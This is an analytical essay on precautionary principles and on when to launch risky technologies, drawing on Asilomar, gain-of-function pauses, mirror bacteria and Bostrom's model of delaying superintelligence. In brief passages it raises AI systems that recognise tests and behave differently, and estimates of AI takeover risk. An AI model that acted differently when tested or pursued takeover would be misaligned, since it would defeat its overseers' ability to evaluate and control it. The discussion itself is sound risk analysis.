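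Most of the learning came after the pause. Participants at Asilomar had few measurements of the danger and relied largely on judgement. Researchers later showed that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In 1979 NIH scientists reported putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them, under the strictest containment. The bacteria were far less dangerous than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. The pause was valuable mainly because it gave scientists time to arrange a safe way to learn from experiments.

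Nobody could have known in 1974 that the feared harms would never appear, and the precautions were a small burden compared with a possible epidemic. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was therefore too quick to call the whole exercise a mistake later because those harms had not appeared. Asilomar is an imperfect model for AI, however, because the biologists could test weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, and the bacteria could not recognise a test, as an AI system might.

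The conference did little to resolve moral doubt. Its organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. Historians such as Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky have criticised the scientists for turning a question about what society should do with a new power into a technical one that scientists were best placed to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

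The organisers had a reasonable defence, because a meeting of a few days could hardly have settled the ethics of altering human beings, and trying might have prevented agreement on safety. But they left the moral questions for later without arranging for anyone to answer them. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, making changes they could pass on to their children.

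## Can a precautionary principle guide these decisions?

Four years after Asilomar, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that older ethics could not handle choices of this kind. Its rules mostly concerned neighbours and contemporaries, and people could judge from experience what their acts would do. Technology now lets a few people change the whole world in ways that are hard to predict from experience. Jonas proposed a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas’ works*, 2004).

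Jonas based this duty on the idea that there ought to be human beings and that each generation is responsible for making sure there are, rather than on the claims of future people. This would give the authority a reason to prevent extinction that respect for individual claims could not provide. But it depends on the controversial view that the world would be worse without beings who can take responsibility for it, even if no one were left to miss them.

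Jonas held that people may gamble with their own lives but never with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", as quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books. He allowed an exception for escaping a supreme evil but not for gaining a supreme good, because people can live without the good. A patient with a fatal disease cannot live without a cure, but Jonas was concerned with humanity, which can. He would therefore forbid the authority to launch the technology for the sake of cures and wealth, but he might allow it if it were the only defence against a plague that would kill everyone.

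Because forecasts about technology are unreliable, Jonas also recommended a "heuristic of fear", giving bad forecasts more weight than good ones when everything is at stake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports John Harris and Søren Holm's objection that people who systematically discount evidence of safety will end up with distorted beliefs. One reply is that regulators have different aims from scientists, who try hard not to accept a connection that does not exist. A regulator may do more damage by missing a real one. Toxicologists usually set a limit for humans by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100. They can do this without believing that humans are a hundred times as sensitive. The authority could build in a similar margin of safety without changing its estimate of the danger.

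A rule never to risk catastrophe is harder to defend. Martin Peterson has formulated a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some cut-off. If extinction is worse than the cut-off, the rule excludes launching the technology, and also waiting, since waiting may end in a launch. It may even exclude a permanent ban, leaving the authority with no options, because an asteroid or a plague might kill everyone if the technology was not there to stop it.

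### Weak and strong principles

Governments had begun to adopt precautionary rules before Jonas wrote. West Germany based its environmental policy on one in the mid-1970s, and by 2003 at least fourteen international documents contained some version of the principle. Part of the motive was regret over asbestos. Regulators had waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late for many of the people exposed.

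The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. When the environment faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." cost-effective protective steps. By the same reasoning, the authority could not ignore the danger of a launch just because nobody had proved it. But it would still have to work out whether waiting ten years was a cost-effective way to reduce the danger, so the weak version leaves most of the decision open.

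A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists called for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the threat is not serious or irreversible. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It is more reasonable to read this as requiring the proponent to show safety to some agreed standard, though critics often read it as demanding proof of absolute safety, which nobody could provide. Bearing the burden of proof gives companies a reason to study the dangers of their products, whereas a company that is allowed to proceed until somebody else proves harm may prefer not to know. Under the strong version, the authority would wait until its research met the standard, and would never launch if no research could meet it.

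The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), objects that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Launching the technology might kill everyone, but waiting will let people die of curable diseases, and a permanent ban will let more of them die. The principle rules out all three options if any threat to health is enough to trigger it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, and because they imagine that nature is benign. For example, they notice the harm a new drug might do but forget about the harm done by the disease.

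Defenders could reply that waiting only allows deaths rather than causing them, but this helps only people who already think that causing harm is much worse than allowing it. The more common response is to narrow the principle so that fewer threats trigger it.

### The least bad worst case

Maximin, one candidate for a precautionary principle, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody knows them, but it can be far too cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 points or 6, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up eight points if things go well to gain one if they go badly.

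Stephen Gardiner, adapting conditions from John Rawls, argued in 2006 for using maximin only when four things are true:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In the first you either get $100 or get shot, and in the second you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. It makes sense to choose the second, because an extra $50 matters very little compared with being shot.

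The authority may well meet the first, third and fourth conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on whose gains it considers. A healthy person who is content with the world might care little about what the technology offers, but a dying patient may care a great deal.

The fourth condition also matters more than it seems to. In the table, as before, a launch brings 10 points in the first ten years and then 100 if the technology is safe or −100 if it is dangerous. The authority waits for a review and follows its verdict, which could be wrong.

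| | Launch now | Wait ten years | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, review correct | 110 | 100 | 0 |
| Dangerous, review correct | −90 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, review wrong | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous, review wrong | −90 | −100 | 0 |

If the authority considers a mistaken review unrealistic, only the top two rows matter, and waiting and never launching tie under maximin with a worst score of 0. If it considers a mistake realistic, maximin selects a permanent ban. Maximin then also ranks waiting below launching at once, no matter how unlikely the mistake is, because a disastrous launch in ten years would come without the early benefits.

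Some economists prefer minimax regret, which takes account of lost benefits. For each row, the authority works out how far each option falls short of the best one, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. With the top two rows, the largest shortfalls are 90 for launching, 10 for waiting and 110 for a ban, so the authority waits. With all four rows, the figure for waiting rises to 110 and the others stay the same, so it launches. The authority has to judge how likely a mistaken review is before it can decide which rows to include, even though both rules are supposed to work without probabilities.

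Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defends maximin against economists who say that people always act as if they had probabilities in mind. He points out that one could infer probabilities from the way his Labradors avoid cars, but that does not mean the dogs know the odds. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10 per cent or 60. He also discusses the objection that Gardiner's conditions make the principle trivial, since anyone should avoid a catastrophe if doing so requires giving up almost nothing, though he thinks other objections have more force. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing enormous gains in health, safety and wealth, so the second condition fails in the cases where people most need advice. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, expresses doubt that any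 single formula can capture what careful people do, and takes its examples from the varied precautions navigators use.

### Precautions in proportion

Daniel Steel's 2014 version of the principle is a template with three blanks: a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. The precaution might be to postpone a technology, ban it or study it further, according to *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Steel requires the three parts to be in proportion, which involves two tests. The consistency test requires that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. The efficiency test requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

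Suppose the authority fills in the blanks as "if there is credible evidence that a step could kill millions of people, do not take it". This rule fails the consistency test, because millions of people would also die if the authority waited. If the specified harm is human extinction instead, the rule forbids launching now and permits waiting, unless there is also credible evidence that humanity will die out without the technology. Waiting is then preferable to a permanent ban on efficiency grounds, provided the review protects people about as well as a ban would.

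But the authority could also keep "millions of deaths" as the harm and raise the standard of evidence to near certainty. Deaths from disease meet that standard but a disaster does not, so this version is consistent and tells the authority to launch. Steel would reject it because he also holds that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat, and this version would ignore a possible extinction because nobody had proved it. His approach therefore favours waiting, and it explains why better than the strong principle does. It still relies on the authority's choice of which harm to guard against, and a patient could fairly ask why the authority did not choose deaths from disease.

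Sunstein has proposed two principles of his own. The first, from *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), is that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later. This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value. For the authority, it would mean giving up ten years of cures. The second principle concerns catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) justifies it partly on the grounds that people sometimes fail to grasp how bad a catastrophic loss would be, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they leave office.

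By 2024 he had reduced the second principle to two questions that officials can often answer without probabilities: how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Extinction is far worse than ten more years of curable disease, but officials would lose far more by banning the technology permanently than by delaying it. So the authority should probably wait if waiting removes most of the danger. This advice is sensible, but it is closer to ordinary weighing of costs and benefits than to a separate principle, and it does not specify how much extra weight to give the worst case.

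### Counting bad outcomes for more

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a formula for that extra weight. In Buchak (2017), *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, the value of a gamble with two possible outcomes is

worst + r(p) × (best − worst),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is simply p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². A 0.9 chance of 100 points, and otherwise nothing, is then worth 0 + 0.81 × 100 = 81, not 90. For someone so cautious that r is zero for anything short of certainty, the formula gives maximin. With more than two outcomes, one starts from the worst and adds each further improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well.

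A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais supports this approach. People typically prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. These choices cannot both maximise expected value, whatever value a person places on each sum, but Buchak's formula allows both. Scholars disagree about whether this shows that the choices are rational or only that they are common.

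With r(p) = p² and a 60 per cent chance that the technology is safe, the authority's options come out as follows if the review is always correct:

| | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 30 | −90 + 0.36 × 200 = −18 |
| Wait ten years | 60 | 0 + 0.36 × 100 = 36 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the best option under both expected value and the cautious weighting. Launching now is better than a ban under expected value, but worse under the cautious weighting. For launching to be better than a ban, the technology must be at least 45 per cent likely to be safe under expected value, and about 67 per cent under the cautious weighting.

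Buchak thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable, but she argues that an authority choosing for other people should not simply use its own. By default, it should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you cannot tell whether it is a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave him in mild or moderate pain either way. You might reasonably try heat on yourself, but without knowing his attitude to risk you should give him ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Buchak extends this to future people, whose attitudes nobody knows. She suggests that it is just about reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. With r(p) = p², one cares three times as much.

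The shoulder example is persuasive when the choice affects one person, but the authority is choosing for people who want different things. Under Buchak's rule, if the authority knows that a patient with a month to live would welcome the gamble, it should respect that wish, but it cannot do so without imposing the same gamble on everyone else.

Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, shows that respecting people's attitudes to risk can conflict with maximizing total wellbeing even when only two people are affected. Afryea and Beom-seok each have 5 units of wellbeing. A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function r(p) = p², so each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But the toss is certain to raise their total from 10 to 11, so a decision-maker must either toss the coin against both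 their wishes or accept a total that is certain to be lower. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* makes a similar objection, that Buchak's method can recommend policies that every rational person affected would reject.

Non-consequentialists can simply respect the wishes of Afryea and Beom-seok. But they would need a way to extend this to people who will exist only if the authority chooses a particular option, and Andreas Mogensen argues that no known method does this acceptably.

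Richard Pettigrew found that a utilitarian who was cautious on behalf of future people might have to work towards human extinction, which Jonas's caution was meant to prevent. If humanity's future has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 100 points and a 30 per cent chance of containing so much suffering that it is worth −100, its expected value is 40. But squaring the 70 per cent chance to reflect risk aversion gives a risk-weighted value of −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2, which is worse than the 0 points for painless extinction. Pettigrew regards this as a reason to distrust the method of combining a theory of value with a theory of risk and accepting whatever follows.

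### The pause on pathogen research

Precaution is especially hard to apply when research into a danger could itself cause the harm. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape from a laboratory and start one. Such work is the most controversial kind of gain-of-function research, a broad term for experiments that give an organism new abilities.

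In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and H5N1 in its own laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier for mammals to catch through the air. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, including some that adapted the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test treatments. The NIH eventually let ten of the projects resume.

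The evidence about the danger was very poor. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied with an estimate of less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Accidents at government laboratories had shown that good laboratories make mistakes, but none involved viruses that had been made more transmissible, so they could not settle the argument. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one.

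The COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin is still disputed, revived the argument. According to PolicyRisk's summary, President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready. The White House missed its deadline for that policy. Reason (2025) quoted the geneticist Bryce Nickels, who had briefly advised the NIH on the policy and saw no practical reason for the delay. Other critics of the research feared that the restrictions would be weak.

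The policy that followed in July 2026 banned federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, rather than pausing it, and added closer review of other life sciences research, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The definition of dangerous gain-of-function research covers seven kinds of result, including spreading more easily, resisting treatment, evading vaccines and infecting new hosts, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus.

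The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could hinder the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Other specialists made the same complaint in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). These predictions will be hard to check, as will supporters' claim that the ban could prevent a pandemic, because nobody can know whether a cancelled experiment would have produced a vaccine or caused an outbreak.

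Sunstein's objection fits this case well, because many people could die whether or not the research is done. Gardiner's first condition clearly holds, since expert estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. The second depends on whether scientists could learn nearly as much from safer methods, such as studying viruses already circulating or proteins that cannot infect anyone. Lipsitch has argued that they could, but many virologists disagree. On Steel's approach, the breadth of the 2026 definition is a concern, because a wider ban is more likely to stop work that protects people. For example, an experiment that shows how a germ becomes resistant to a drug might also help doctors keep the drug effective.

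### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued in *Science* that it might be possible within 10 to 30 years and that nobody should do it. Two of them recalled in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards it.

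They feared that immune systems would fail to stop mirror bacteria, because these systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either, so the bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants with little to check them. The evidence is indirect. According to BBC Science Focus, mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses. These properties make the proteins attractive as medicines but are also a reason to worry about a living cell made of them.

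The immunologist quoted in AAI (2025), a publication of the American Association of Immunologists, thought the warning about mirror bacteria needed a deeper discussion of how immune systems might respond and of the many drugs that might work against the bacteria. Ruslan Medzhitov, one of the scientists who issued the warning, told the association that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed because an escape could devastate the world. Fully testing the immune responses and drugs would require making mirror bacteria, which the warning was meant to prevent.

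So far the restraint has been mostly voluntary. Nautilus' *What to Know About Mirror Life* reports that some researchers who had considered making mirror organisms have stopped. A 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar produced a statement that opposed creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

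Gardiner's conditions fit this case better than any other discussed here. There are no reliable probabilities, the worst case is unacceptable, and many people who know the field find the threat credible. Giving up the organism also sacrifices fairly little, because chemists can make mirror molecules for use as drugs without making a living cell. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) lists more stable medicines, long-term data storage and new platforms for bioengineering among the hoped-for benefits, but no patients are waiting for mirror bacteria the way they are for the authority's cures. Sunstein might call this a trivial case. Yet capable scientists worked towards such organisms for years before they noticed the danger, so a principle that makes people look for ways to avoid catastrophe without giving up much may be useful even if its advice then seems obvious.

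The main disagreement is about how early to stop. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others think it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, would be a convenient way to produce mirror drugs but also a major step towards a mirror cell. Stopping before the mirror ribosome would give up a substantial benefit, so Gardiner's second condition is much harder to meet for the ribosome than for the organism.

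### The proactionary principle

Max More proposed an alternative to the precautionary principle after a 2004 summit held by the Extropy Institute. More is a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to overcome human limits. *The Proactionary Principle* starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. Under this principle, decision-makers should count the benefits that would be lost through a restriction, treat natural and technological risks alike, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. They should consider restrictions only when the possible harm is both severe and significantly likely, and should keep them proportionate.

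More argues that precaution, applied widely in the past, would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. He also complains that its supporters assume the worst about new technology while assuming that regulation does no harm. This criticism, which is close to Sunstein's, is fair to the strong principle but less fair to the Rio wording, which covers only cost-effective measures. More acknowledges that limit but still rejects all versions as biased against progress.

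More's own principle is weakest where the danger is unprecedented. It ranks known threats above hypothetical ones, so it will tend to give low priority to a disaster that has never happened. He wants people to learn by acting and to compensate for or repair any damage, but neither would be possible after a launch that killed everyone. He also gives priority to immediate and more certain threats as well as to irreversible ones. These priorities conflict in the authority's case, because the deaths from disease are immediate and the possible extinction is permanent.

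Even so, the authority might justify a wait on More's terms. If there were good evidence of a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the danger would be severe and significantly likely. A fuller version of *The Proactionary Principle* also calls for a trigger that makes decision-makers revisit a restriction once conditions may have changed. The ten-year review would provide that trigger, but a permanent ban would not. If the chance were one in a million, supporters of delay would probably fail to meet More's burden of proof, while supporters of a launch might still fail to meet Wingspread's.

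The choice between the two burdens is partly a choice about who should lose when the evidence is poor. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, point out that people tend to demand more or less knowledge before acting depending on what they stand to gain or lose. An energy company gains from extracting fossil fuels sooner and does not bear all the harm from contamination, while neighbors worried about their water would rather wait for more certainty. In the authority's case, a healthy person has reason to want proof of safety before the launch, while a dying patient has reason to want the launch to go ahead unless it is proven unsafe.

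## What does delay cost, and how much risk is worth taking to avoid it?

For a dying patient, waiting for proof of safety is itself dangerous. At 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 620 million people will die during the authority's ten-year wait, and the technology might have saved many of them. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* quotes a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." That is probably true, but haste may kill people too. Anyone arguing against restraint needs to estimate the deaths from delay and from haste, and to decide whose lives to count.

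### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the largest estimate of the loss from delay, counting everyone who might ever live. Suppose advanced technology could support ten billion people around each of the roughly ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling those stars would mean tens of trillions fewer lives.

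This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay uses up a tiny part of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. Let P be the chance that humanity survives to settle the stars, T the number of years it could then flourish, and d the delay. The expected value is proportional to

P × (T − d).

If T is a billion years, raising P from 0.90 to 0.91 makes up for a delay of about 11 million years. The authority's ten-year wait would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chances by one in a hundred million. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use that term for the loss from extinction rather than from delay.

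This calculation assumes that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. If war or an engineered plague had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, ten years of waiting would have to improve the odds of a safe launch by about 1 per cent to offset that risk. In a 2021 model that Bostrom cites, Binder found that the best time to launch is when the rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of this background risk. That could still mean a long wait, but not millions of years.

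So on the impersonal view, delay matters mainly because it affects the chance of eventual success. The view gives little support to people who want to hurry for the sake of today's patients. Their best argument rests on the person-affecting view, and Bostrom made it 23 years later.

### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, which concentrates the danger in a single day but may bring many healthy years. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that critics of AI companies often make, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive will die within decades if medicine does not improve.

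The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so the average person has roughly 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07 per cent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If that rate held for life, a person could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

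If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching gives more expected years than refusing when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

The general formula also allows for life getting better or worse. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying without the technology and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying can expect to live 1/m years, so life is worth q0/m0 without the launch and q1/m1 after a success. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, or

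x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

The formula gives these break-even risks:

| Expected years left after a successful launch | Life no better | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no gain) | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

The famous figure therefore depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence cured many diseases but did not stop ageing, and people gained only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be one in three. The break-even risk would be higher if life also became much more pleasant.

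Researchers' estimates of the risk can be compared with these thresholds. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports a large survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 per cent. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if people build AI as fast as they can. A takeover need not kill everyone, but if it did, a 50 per cent risk would be well below the 1,400-year threshold but above the 60-year one, unless life also improved.

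Passing the test shows only that launching now is better than never launching, so it is not a reason to launch today. A patient who would accept a 50 per cent risk of dying in surgery should still wait a month if a better surgeon is coming and the illness allows it. Christiano accepts that AI could bring great benefits but wants developers to slow down.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. The risk of disaster starts at p0 and falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances, so after t years it is p0 × e^(−rt), where r is the continuous rate of decline. Meanwhile people go on dying at the rate m0. Expected years of life from a launch at time t are

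(1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1.

The first part is the life people can expect to have before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance of surviving it, times the long life that follows. The total is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

or immediately, if the risk is already below that level. At this point the lives that another year of research would save are balanced by the people who would die during the year.

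With Bostrom's values for m0 and m1, 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives the waits below.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |
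| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an earlier launch. When research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, waiting achieves little, and people may as well accept the risk while they are alive to benefit. When it removes 90 per cent each year, nearly all of the risk is gone in a year or two. The longest waits are best when progress falls between these rates, and many are still under ten years. If the risk is extremely high and research does nothing to reduce it, the best choice is never to launch.

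The authority's ten-year delay would be about right if the risk began at 50 per cent and fell by a tenth each year. But the authority would then launch with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. Häggström would refuse such a launch, and most governments would find it hard to defend.

The model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because it assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most deaths come late in that period. If the death rate stayed at its present level, the formula would give a wait of about 20 years in the case where it now gives nine. The real answer would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.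 The constant death rate does not affect the 97 per cent figure, which is calculated directly from life expectancy.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing

So far, the model gives a year of life in the thirtieth century the same value as a year of life next year. The effect of adding a discount rate depends on how good life becomes. The table covers the case where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year.

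| Life after a successful launch | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| No better | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary 40 years is worth about 18. If life gets longer but no better, the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have, so they should be more cautious about launching. But if life after the launch would be ten times as good, an impatient person would not want to put it off. Bostrom points out that the effect of a better life has a limit. Even if life became infinitely good, the best wait in this example would be 3.6 years, because the main concern would then be to reach that life at all.

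People may also value extra years less as they get more of them. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics on which a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as good. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, this adjustment would lower the break-even risk only from 97 to 93 per cent.

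Someone who thinks that about seventy years is a full life, with little to gain beyond it, would want a much later launch. Bostrom replies that long life seems unattractive mainly because old people are often ill and lonely, which the technology would change. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value being alive, but much weaker evidence that they would gamble with their lives. People unwilling to give up more than a month might well refuse the gamble.

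### Why the pause should come late

Safety research probably advances unevenly. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", a burst of progress, once they have the system and can examine it, run it under restrictions and use it to help with research. In his model, very rapid progress lasts for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress for several more years. After that, only fundamental research is left.

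If this is right, a month of waiting is worth most just after the system becomes available. Across a wide range of settings, the best pause before full deployment lasts between a few months and a few years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Where the decision-maker can also control how fast the system arrives, it is often best to speed up the early stage to leave more time for the late one.

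He also lets researchers test the system during the pause. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing disaster fails each test 30 per cent of the time. Suppose the authority thinks the risk is equally likely to be 80 per cent or 5 per cent, for an overall risk of 42.5 per cent. If the system passes one test, the overall risk drops to about 18 per cent, because a very dangerous system would probably have failed. If the authority is instead unsure whether the risk is 20 or 10 per cent, passing a test barely changes its estimate. With testing, the best plan is to keep working until the results are good enough and then launch, rather than to set a fixed date.

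The windfall is an assumption, though, and it is least secure for systems that behave differently when they detect a test. The plan also relies on people being able to stop when commercial and military pressure is greatest. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. In September 2026, according to Noahpinion, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also called for slowing the pace of improvement so that risk prevention could keep up. If they are right, hurrying through the early stage could leave too little time to make the late pause possible.

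### What the model leaves out

Bostrom sets aside future generations, digital minds and considerations he calls "arcane", such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. The model also assumes that one person can set the launch date, but nobody controls it, and attempts to change it may backfire. For example, a pause could push work into military programmes, or end with a sudden jump in AI capabilities if chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime. He concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström finds such disclaimers inadequate. He also faults Bostrom for publishing this half of the analysis first, since disaster may strike before the other half appears.

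Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which is where the comparison with surgery is weakest. A launch affects eight billion people at once, including those who refused, and they would not all want the same date. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch after about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly 13 years.

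Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He argues that giving priority to the worse off would bring the launch forward, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. This is a serious answer to whose interests should count most, but it does not explain what entitles anyone to make the choice for the others.

Another criticism is that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would think the question mad. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a 95 per cent risk on them on the grounds that they are confused about what they really want. He offers no survey, so the guess could be wrong, but many people plainly want their children to outlive them and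 humanity to continue.

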